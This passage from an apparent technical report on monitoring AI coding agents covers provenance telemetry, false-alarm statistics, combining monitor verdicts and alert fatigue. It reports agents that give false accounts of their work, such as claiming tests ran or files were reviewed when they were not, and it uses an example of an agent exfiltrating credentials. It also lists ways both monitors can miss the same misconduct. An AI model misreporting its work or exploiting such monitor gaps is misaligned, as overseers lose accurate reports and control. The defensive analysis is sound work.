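Hossain and colleagues let labels fade only in programs that appear harmless, because they assume a program corrupted by malicious input will misbehave soon after reading it. In data from two simulated attack campaigns, this rule and another that weakens labels as they pass through files reduced false alarms more than tenfold and made graphs 35 times smaller, without losing any significant attacker activity. The assumption may not hold for agents, since malicious text can stay in an agent's prompt for hours before a task makes it relevant.

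The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) concludes that such methods only reduce the problem and that the fundamental solution is to collect finer-grained data. Tracking individual bytes would show which inputs ended up in which outputs, but Hossain and colleagues put the slowdown at two to ten times.

Some designs accept false links in order to miss fewer real ones. Agent-Warden tracks processes and files but not prompts. When a child process exits, the system links its parent to whatever influenced the child, even if no data passed between parent and child. Cui and colleagues chose this rule so that an agent's actions could still be traced when it worked through short-lived programs. Agent-Warden's overhead was only 0.2% to 3.5%, but investigators have to sort out the false links.

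### Mismatches in the failing build

A linked record lets a monitor compare what the agent wrote with how its actions affected the machine. The second row below adds an invented claim about tests to the failing build example, because the agent's real closing message was true.

| Mismatch | In the agent's text | In the system record |
|---|---|---|
| An action never mentioned | The closing message covers only the dependency and the build | A connection to 203.0.113.7 |
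| A claimed action that never happened | "I also ran the full test suite" | No test program started |
| An effect wider than stated | A plan to find a stored key and test it | The script opened the whole credentials file and sent data outside |

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' closing reports with their tool calls in 5,115 real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later had to correct the work, so it is a poor warning sign.

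Checking whether an agent did what it claimed doesn't require guessing what it intended. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found agents reporting that all tests had passed when no test program had run, and that changes had been uploaded when the log contained no upload. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reported a payment confirmation that had never appeared on its screen, then created calendar entries for the booking.

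But false claims are also common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files. Agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. A false claim is a good reason to check the work, but it is weak evidence of misalignment by itself because many false claims may come from carelessness.

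A monitor also has to check that the events it finds support the whole claim. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy." The service was healthy but still running the old version. A monitor that looked only for a successful health check would have accepted the claim.

Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the earlier conversation and tool records. In a test on 2,356 claims, it detected 87% of the unfaithful ones, with a false-alarm rate of about 2% and a precision of 91%. The same model detected 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success using a model to judge claims that their matching rules couldn't settle. In a sample of 99 claims, the model found support for 67%, while a human coder found support for 36%.

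System records could settle some of the remaining disputes. The detector wrongly flagged one report that installing packages had created a certain file. The transcript included no later check that the file existed, but a log of file writes would have shown whether it was created. More importantly, these studies compared reports with tool records, which can omit what a script does.

A monitor has to search the whole record to find effects that are wider than the agent stated. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate pass for unrequested side effects, such as extra items in a shopping cart, because nobody can list them all in advance. For the failing build, the monitor would check every file and every address that the script used against the agent's stated plan to test a key.

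Even then, opening a file and later sending data doesn't prove that the data came from the file, as *Program-object Level Data Flow Analysis with Applications* points out. The script sent encrypted data, so the system record alone leaves some doubt about where the data came from. The agent wrote the script in an earlier tool call, so the linked record includes its source code, which would resolve most of that doubt.

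A monitor should compare an agent's closing report with its actions, since comparing the report with the agent's plan can be misleading. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of what they had done. The plan and the report may then agree while both are wrong. Recorded reasoning appeared in only 11.5% of the sessions, usually as short fragments that looked like summaries.

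### Remote tools, unreadable traffic and shared services

An agent may use tools that run on another company's servers, such as a hosted database or a web search. The agent's machine then logs the request and the reply, but not what the server did in between. AgentLoupe's label extends only as far as the local socket. To trace the action further, the operator needs the server's log and an identifier that appears in both logs, such as a request number.

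Labels for remote data also tend to be crude. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line program for agents that labels data by how secret and trustworthy it is. The program gives everything from one server address the same label, so it can't distinguish a company's own project on GitHub from a stranger's comment there.

Reading the model traffic can fail too. AgentLoupe depends on probes in known encryption libraries and on markers in OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats, so an agent that used a different library or format could go unlabeled. If the harness runs in a provider's cloud and sends only commands to the company's machine, the model traffic never passes through that machine. Even when the traffic is readable, the reasoning may be encrypted, as it is in Codex.

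The harness can make the link instead, because it carries out each tool call. FlowSh runs each command in its own control group, a Linux feature that keeps a set of processes together, and counts every file those processes open as an input to the command. This avoids guessing from an event's timing which call caused it, but it requires support from the harness. FlowSh also ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, which caused 21 of its 86 failed runs on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Because it gives all the command's outputs the same label, it may link a file to data that the command read only after writing the file.

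When many agents share a service that runs as one long-lived program, such as a package server, a label from one agent could spread to all the others. AgentLoupe prevents this by blocking labels from other sessions. But if agents are passing messages through the service, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory, the blocked transfers would be the evidence that investigators need.

*HADES* (2024) addresses a similar problem in company networks by separating activity by login session instead of linking everything that passes over a connection. This would work for agents only if each had its own login. If a hundred agents shared an account, the service's log would show what the account did but not which agent did it.

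### The privacy cost of a complete record

Linked records contain far more private material than ordinary telemetry. AgentLoupe stores the text of prompts and responses, which can include source code, customer data and personal remarks. If the agent in the failing build had displayed the credentials file instead of reading it inside a script, the keys would have entered the next prompt and then the monitor's database, where anyone who broke in could read them.

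Wider tracking also records more people's activity. AgentSight's kernel filter limits system records to the agent and the programs it starts. AgentLoupe follows labeled files wherever they go, so it may record some of what an employee does after opening a document the agent edited. AgentLoupe then sends linked records to a language model for analysis, and if an outside company hosts that model, any private text in them leaves the organization.

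An operator can remove known passwords and keys before storing the text, restrict who may read it, and delete it sooner than the system events. But early deletion makes it harder to explain delayed harm. If the operator keeps prompts for only a week and a scheduled job runs a month after the agent created it, the label will point investigators to a deleted prompt.

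## False alarms and combining the two monitors' verdicts

A linked record helps a reviewer judge a run, but a company whose agents complete 100,000 runs a day still has to choose which ones people should review. Misconduct is rare, so even with an accurate monitor, most flagged runs will be harmless. Research on intrusion detection shows how large this problem is and how much a second monitor can reduce it.

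### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small site with a couple of dozen users. Its computers write a million audit records a day, and two intrusions a day affect about ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Bayes' rule then gives the precision, or the share of alarms that are real:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

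With a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, raising detection from 70% to 100% increases the share of real alarms only to about two-thirds.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. Several published detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for the site Axelsson considered, although the hidden Markov model that Warrender and colleagues tested came close to the required rate. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions, but the conclusion holds as long as intrusions are rare.

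Bayes' rule applies to monitoring agents too. As an example with invented rates, suppose that 10 of the 100,000 daily runs are bad, and that the company has one behavioral monitor and one semantic monitor.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Bad runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | 70% | 1% | 7 | about 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Semantic | 80% | 0.5% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

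Either monitor would look good in a published test because bad cases are common there. DeAction's precision, for example, would fall from 89.9% to about 0.1% if only one action in 10,000 were bad.

The base rate can also make a monitor look better than it is. Of the runs that the semantic monitor doesn't flag, 99.998% are harmless, but 99.99% of all runs are harmless.

These figures are per run, but some monitors judge each tool call. If a run contains 250 calls, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per run requires a rate of about 1 in 50,000 per call. The rate for the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode is about 200 times higher.

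### Requiring both alarms or accepting either

The company could send a run to a reviewer only when both monitors flag it, or whenever either one does. The results of either rule are easiest to calculate if the monitors' errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one monitor on a harmless run doesn't change the chance of a false alarm from the other. The same must hold for misses on bad runs.

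| Rule | Bad runs caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry alone | 7 | about 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Semantic monitor alone | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| Both must flag the run | 5.6 | 5 | 53% |
| Either may flag the run | 9.4 | about 1,500 | 0.6% |

When the rule requires both alarms, the rates multiply. The detection rate is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.005, or 5 in 100,000. When either alarm is enough, a bad run goes undetected only if both monitors miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time.

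If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, reviewing them would take less than two hours a day when both monitors must flag an action, but about 250 hours a day, or full-time work for 31 people, when a flag from either is enough. Most companies would find the second option impractical, even though it catches the most misconduct.

The two monitors' false alarms are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a company moves to a new package registry. An agent repairing a build reads the stored login and sends it to the new address. The telemetry monitor flags the unfamiliar address, and the semantic monitor flags the transfer of credentials. Both alarms come from the same harmless change, so the second adds little evidence of misconduct.

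If a fifth of the semantic monitor's false alarms also trigger the telemetry monitor, requiring both monitors to flag a run gives about 100 false alarms a day instead of 5. The number of bad runs caught stays at 5.6, so precision falls from 53% to about 5%. Requiring both is still much better than using either monitor alone, but it creates nearly 18 hours of work a day.

The company can get a good estimate of the monitors' shared false alarms within days by counting the runs that both flag, because almost all of its runs are harmless. It can then look for common causes, such as the new registry, and update both monitors before the next similar change.

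These results depend heavily on the base rate, which is harder to measure. If only one run a day were bad, the rule that requires both monitors to flag a run would have a precision of about 10% with independent false alarms and 0.6% with the overlap.

### Weighing the alarms

Requiring both alarms and accepting either are only two of the possible rules. Two yes-or-no verdicts can come out in four ways, and a rule specifies whether to raise an alarm for each, so there are 16 possible rules for two monitors and 256 for three.

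Gu, Cárdenas and Lee (2008), in *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems*, use a likelihood ratio to choose among these rules, as Jung and colleagues did for port scans. The ratio is the probability of a set of verdicts if the run is bad, divided by the probability of those verdicts if the run is harmless.

In the invented case, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.01 = 70 for an alarm from the telemetry monitor and 0.8 / 0.005 = 160 for one from the semantic monitor. The absence of an alarm is also evidence, with ratios of about 0.3 for telemetry and 0.2 for the semantic monitor. If the monitors' errors are independent, the ratios multiply. Adding their logarithms is equivalent and makes it easy to include more monitors.

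| Telemetry | Semantic monitor | Sum of logarithms (base 10) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the run is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 1.8 + 2.2 = 4.0 | 11,200 | 53% |
| No alarm | Alarm | −0.5 + 2.2 = 1.7 | 48 | 0.5% |
| Alarm | No alarm | 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1 | 14 | 0.1% |
| No alarm | No alarm | −0.5 − 0.7 = −1.2 | 0.06 | 0.0006% |

Reviewers can read the runs in this order and stop when they run out of time. Alternatively, the company can set a threshold from the costs of its errors. A run is worth reviewing if its likelihood ratio is greater than

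(harmless runs / bad runs) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

There are 9,999 harmless runs for each bad one. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9,999 / 500, or about 20. At that threshold, the company should review every run that the semantic monitor flags and ignore those that only telemetry flags.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best rule | Bad runs caught | False alarms |
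|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 206 | Both must flag the run | 5.6 | 5 |
| 207 to 710 | The semantic monitor must flag it | 8 | about 500 |
| 711 to about 164,000 | Either may flag it | 9.4 | about 1,500 |
| More than that | Review every run | 10 | 99,990 |

Flagging a run when either monitor raises an alarm, rather than using the semantic monitor alone, catches 1.4 more bad runs a day and adds 995 false alarms, or about 711 for each extra bad run caught. This is worthwhile only if missing a bad run does more harm than about 711 false alarms. A company might accept that ratio for agents that can move money, but only a much lower one for agents that format documents.

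Gu and colleagues show that ranking by the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible detection rate for any false-alarm rate, and the lowest expected loss. For two monitors, it also leaves at most five of the 16 rules to consider: the four in the table and the rule that never raises an alarm.

This guarantee requires correct ratios, which adding logarithms gives only if the two monitors' errors are independent. If a fifth of the semantic monitor's false alarms also trigger a telemetry alarm, the true ratio for two alarms is 560, a twentieth of the value obtained by addition. When the errors are not independent, the company should estimate how often each combination of verdicts occurs instead of multiplying the separate rates.

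When two detectors are statistically dependent, an alarm from only one of them can be evidence against the thing they are meant to detect. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the likelihood ratio is 5 when both detectors raise an alarm, 2 when neither does, and less than 1 when only one does. If flagging only the cases with two alarms misses too many, the best next step is therefore to also flag the cases with none. Something similar could happen with agents if ordinary work often set off one monitor, while an agent that controlled the machine silenced both.

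To test the method, Gu and colleagues recorded 30 minutes of web traffic at Georgia Tech's College of Computing, about 5 million packets. They used half of it to train the system and added web attacks to the other half at a base rate of 0.082%. They combined three detectors: Snort, which looks for known attack patterns, and PAYL and NetAD, which look for unusual bytes in the traffic.

In this test, an alarm from PAYL alone was stronger evidence of an attack than alarms from both Snort and NetAD without PAYL. A majority vote would have ranked these cases in the wrong order. According to the paper's abstract, the likelihood-ratio rule outperformed four other rules on several data sets: majority voting, weighted voting, requiring an alarm from every detector, and accepting an alarm from any detector.

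These experiments involved network attacks, so mathematics and analogy are the only grounds for expecting the rule to work best for an agent's telemetry and transcript too. The main practical obstacle is estimating the detection rates, because companies have few real cases of misconduct, but moderate errors in these estimates do little harm. If telemetry caught only 35% of bad runs instead of 70%, the ratio for its alarm would be 35 instead of 70, and the logarithm would fall from 1.8 to 1.5. A tenfold error in the false-alarm rate would do more damage, but the company can measure that rate on its ordinary runs.

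### When both monitors miss the same agent

Overlapping false alarms waste reviewers' time, whereas overlapping misses let misconduct through. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a formula for the chance that two detectors both miss an attack:

probability that both miss = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other, and negative if each detector is strong where the other is weak. Two detectors that never exchange information can still have a positive covariance, because they face the same attacks.

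Suppose half of the bad runs contact an outside address and half stay within the project folder. The company already has the telemetry monitor and can add one of two semantic monitors, which have the same average miss rate.

| Monitor | Misses when the run contacts an outside address | Misses when it stays in the folder | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Semantic monitor A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
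| Semantic monitor B | 30% | 10% | 20% |

If errors are independent within each kind of run, 8% of bad runs get past both telemetry and monitor A, while 4% get past both telemetry and monitor B. A company that flags a run when either alarm goes off should therefore pair telemetry with B, because that pair catches 96% of bad runs, compared with 92% for telemetry and A.

If the company acts only when both monitors raise an alarm, however, it should choose A. Monitors with different weaknesses are less likely to flag the same bad run, so the company would catch 5.8 of 10 bad runs with A and 5.4 with B. Pairing monitors with different weaknesses improves detection only if the company acts on a single alarm.

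Littlewood and Strigini also give an upper limit that doesn't require independence within each kind of run. For each kind, the share that both monitors miss can't exceed the miss rate of the better monitor. With monitor B, that rate is 10% for both kinds, so the pair can miss at most 10% of all bad runs. With monitor A, the limit is 20%, which is no better than A alone.

To use this result, a company needs detection rates for each kind of misconduct and each set of working conditions, because a single average would make A and B look identical. The formula holds for any pair of monitors, but the evidence about the covariance's typical size comes from software reliability. In experiments with several versions of the same program, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, and in some experiments the covariance was far larger than the product of the failure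 rates. Using several versions still improved reliability on average.

An agent's telemetry and transcript differ more than two versions of a program do, but several causes could still make both monitors miss the same agent:

- **A long, busy run.** Telemetry collectors can lose events under heavy load, as Linux Audit did, and Anthropic's monitor caught fewer harmful actions when they were surrounded by a lot of other text.
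- **A shared list of trusted addresses.** If someone adds 203.0.113.7 to the list by mistake, both monitors will accept the connection in the failing build.
- **An exemption for a whole class of work.** If a company excludes research runs from both monitors, their accuracy on other runs is irrelevant.
- **The same language model in both monitors.** Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its telemetry. If a company used one model for both this job and reading transcripts, a weakness in that model could affect both.
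- **Harm within the agent's permissions.** A payment can get past both monitors if it breaks a rule that nobody gave the semantic monitor.

Running the monitors on separate machines addresses none of these causes. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish this kind of separation from "tailored diversity," in which designers make each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. For agents, designers could give the semantic monitor detailed rules about payments, which telemetry can't judge, and use telemetry to follow the scripts whose text the semantic monitor doesn't receive.

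### Grouping alarms about the same event

A single bad run or harmless change can trigger dozens of alarms. Alert correlation groups alarms that probably concern the same event so that a person can review them together. *Probabilistic Alert Correlation* (Valdes and Skinner, 2001) does this by comparing each new alarm with existing groups.

Their system compares only the features that both alarms include, such as the machine, address, time and type of attack. It calculates a similarity between 0 and 1 for each feature, then averages these similarities, weighting each feature by how strongly it should match if the alarms are related. For example, the source address gets a low weight for attacks that usually forge it. The system adds the new alarm to the most similar group if the average is above a threshold, and otherwise starts a new group.

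In the failing build, a network sensor and a semantic monitor might both raise an alarm about the script. With invented weights, the comparison could look like this:

| Feature | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1 | 0.9 |
| Outside address | 1 | 0.8 |
| Time | 1 | 0.5 |
| Type of alarm | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The weighted average is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.15) / 2.5 = 0.94, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would group the alarms. An operator can also set a minimum similarity for any feature. For example, if the machine has to match exactly, alarms from two different machines will stay separate however similar they are otherwise.

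Valdes and Skinner change these settings to group first repeated alerts from one sensor, then alerts from different sensors about one incident, and finally the successive steps of an attack. In three weeks of live data, the system reduced 4,439 alerts to 604 groups. One group connected ten small probes, spread over six days and eleven target addresses, that were part of one slow port sweep. In a simulated attack of about 15 minutes, more than 1,000 alerts made the important ones hard to find, and the system reduced the total nearly fiftyfold.

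The live example is better than Valdes and Skinner's usual result, which their summary gives as a reduction of one-half to two-thirds in live use. More importantly, having fewer items to review doesn't mean detection is better. They don't report how often the system grouped unrelated alerts, and a wrong grouping could hide a real attack among nuisance alarms. They tested the system on network attacks, so its value for agents is also an analogy. Agent runs do have an advantage, because a run number can link many alarms exactly, without estimating similarity.

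Grouping alarms can also discard evidence. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center's monitoring tool, Zeek, combined the alerts from one attacker's scan into a single summary that omitted the scanned addresses. As a result, the researchers could identify the target in only 52% of 14.4 million alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which the center keeps for only two years. A company that groups agents' alarms should therefore keep the original alarms too.

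Analysts should group related alerts before doing any calculation with likelihood ratios. Ten alarms from one sensor about one connection are not independent evidence, and adding their log likelihood ratios would make an ordinary false alarm look like near-certain misconduct. Counts of ungrouped alerts can also mislead. Yang and colleagues linked 1,114 alerts to successful attacks between December 2020 and July 2022, but 1,101 came from a single compromised database server.

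### Letting a cheap monitor choose what an expensive one reads

Having a language model read 100,000 transcripts a day may cost too much. A company can instead use telemetry to choose which transcripts the model reads, as Google's system for detecting anomalous agents does. This produces the same alarms as requiring both monitors to flag a run, but the model doesn't have to read most of the transcripts.

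The table continues the invented case, again on the assumption that the two monitors' errors are independent. In the last row, the company lowers the telemetry threshold, which raises the detection rate to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 10%.

| First stage | Runs the semantic monitor reads | Most bad runs it could catch | Bad runs it catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 10 | 8 | about 500 |
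| Telemetry, usual threshold | about 1,000 | 7 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Telemetry, lower threshold | about 10,000 | 9 | 7.2 | 50 |

The semantic monitor can catch only the bad runs that telemetry flags first. At the usual threshold, telemetry flags 7 of the 10 bad runs, so even a perfect semantic monitor would miss 3. Lowering the threshold raises the number flagged to 9 and still avoids 90% of the reading. A first stage should therefore have a much lower threshold than a monitor whose alarms go directly to people.

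The semantic monitor checks only the runs that the first stage flags, so it can catch the least when misconduct leaves no trace in telemetry. If the first stage flags false reports no more often than honest ones, flagging 10% of runs instead of 1% means the semantic monitor still checks only 10% of the false reports. For such misconduct, the company has to choose which runs to check in some other way, such as by how much damage a false report could do.

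The semantic monitor can show what telemetry misses by reading a random sample of the runs telemetry did not flag, but it would do so slowly. With telemetry at its usual threshold, a 1% sample would add about 990 runs a day, and the semantic monitor would find a bad one about every six weeks.

Claude Code's auto mode has the same kind of limit, although both of its stages read the same text. The first pass flags 93.4% of real unauthorized actions, so auto mode can't catch more than that, however good Anthropic makes the second pass.

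*Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann, 2017) describes a staged system at Microsoft that looked for logins from unusual places. The first version had a false-alarm rate of 28%, which meant 280 million suspicious logins. Microsoft then added rules that recognized company proxies, mobile networks and likely travel, and the false-alarm rate fell below 0.001%.

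The rules worked because they included facts the statistical model lacked. But such rules can also filter out alerts about real attacks, since an intruder who connects through a company proxy looks like an employee doing the same. The improvement in the false-alarm rate does not account for attacks missed this way.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also recommend changing how legitimate users behave before improving the detector. Microsoft's engineers were supposed to request administrator rights through a system that granted them temporarily, but many skipped this step while debugging, which made them almost indistinguishable from attackers. Once a company enforces such a procedure, skipping it becomes a useful warning sign.

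This advice could work well for agents, because a company can change an agent's tools and permissions. If every agent had to get credentials through one approved tool, no legitimate repair would need to open the credentials file directly. The script in the failing build would then stand out in telemetry, and the semantic monitor would no longer have to judge whether the agent had a good reason for opening the file.

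### How people respond to too many alarms

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer examines every alarm and judges it correctly. In 2000, Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. Even the rule that requires both monitors to raise an alarm is barely acceptable by that standard, because its precision is 53%, which means 47% of its alarms are false.

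*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who worked in security operations centers, the teams that monitor an organization's networks, and interviews with 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and 2 disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming and 4 did not. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited participants through senior managers, so these proportions may not be typical.

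The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. The interviews suggest that most of these alarms are what analysts call benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects the activity it was built to detect, but the organization has a legitimate reason for that activity. One company sold a product with "drop table" in its name. Attackers use the same words as a database command, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't turn off the rule because it might catch a real attack.

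Yang and colleagues measured this at the supercomputing center. Of 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, at least 49% were benign triggers, 27% were failed attacks and 0.01% came from successful attacks. The researchers couldn't determine the cause of the other 24%. Even after automatic blocking, a team of nine had about 13,800 alerts a day to handle, or about 1,500 each. Despite this volume, 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 could not be detected from the network alerts.

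Benign triggers will probably be common with agents as well, since many honest repairs involve reading a credentials file. To judge these alarms, the reviewer needs to know what the developer asked for and what the company allows. A more accurate detector of credential access wouldn't help, because the access really did happen. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that missing such context slowed them down. In one case, a team investigated a large volume of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about. A record that links each alarm to the developer's request would provide some of this context.

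Too many alarms also change how people work. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts and skim the rest by severity. Both habits create blind spots. If reviewers suppressed all alarms about unfamiliar addresses during the move to a new registry, they would also suppress the one about 203.0.113.7.

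A correct alarm can fail even after someone reads it. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that in 2013, a new detection tool at the retailer Target found the malware attackers were using to steal customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security center in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that feature off. The same thing can happen when the intruder is an agent, as with the port-sweep alert at OpenAI, which didn't stop the run.

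Reviewers can also misjudge the alarms they examine. If they recognized four-fifths of the bad runs, they would catch about 4.5 of the 5.6 that reach them each day under the strictest rule. The reasons for their verdicts also matter. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) argues that if analysts can't explain their decisions, they need better decision-support systems. If a company used past verdicts to adjust its monitors, a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason would give little guidance about the next case.
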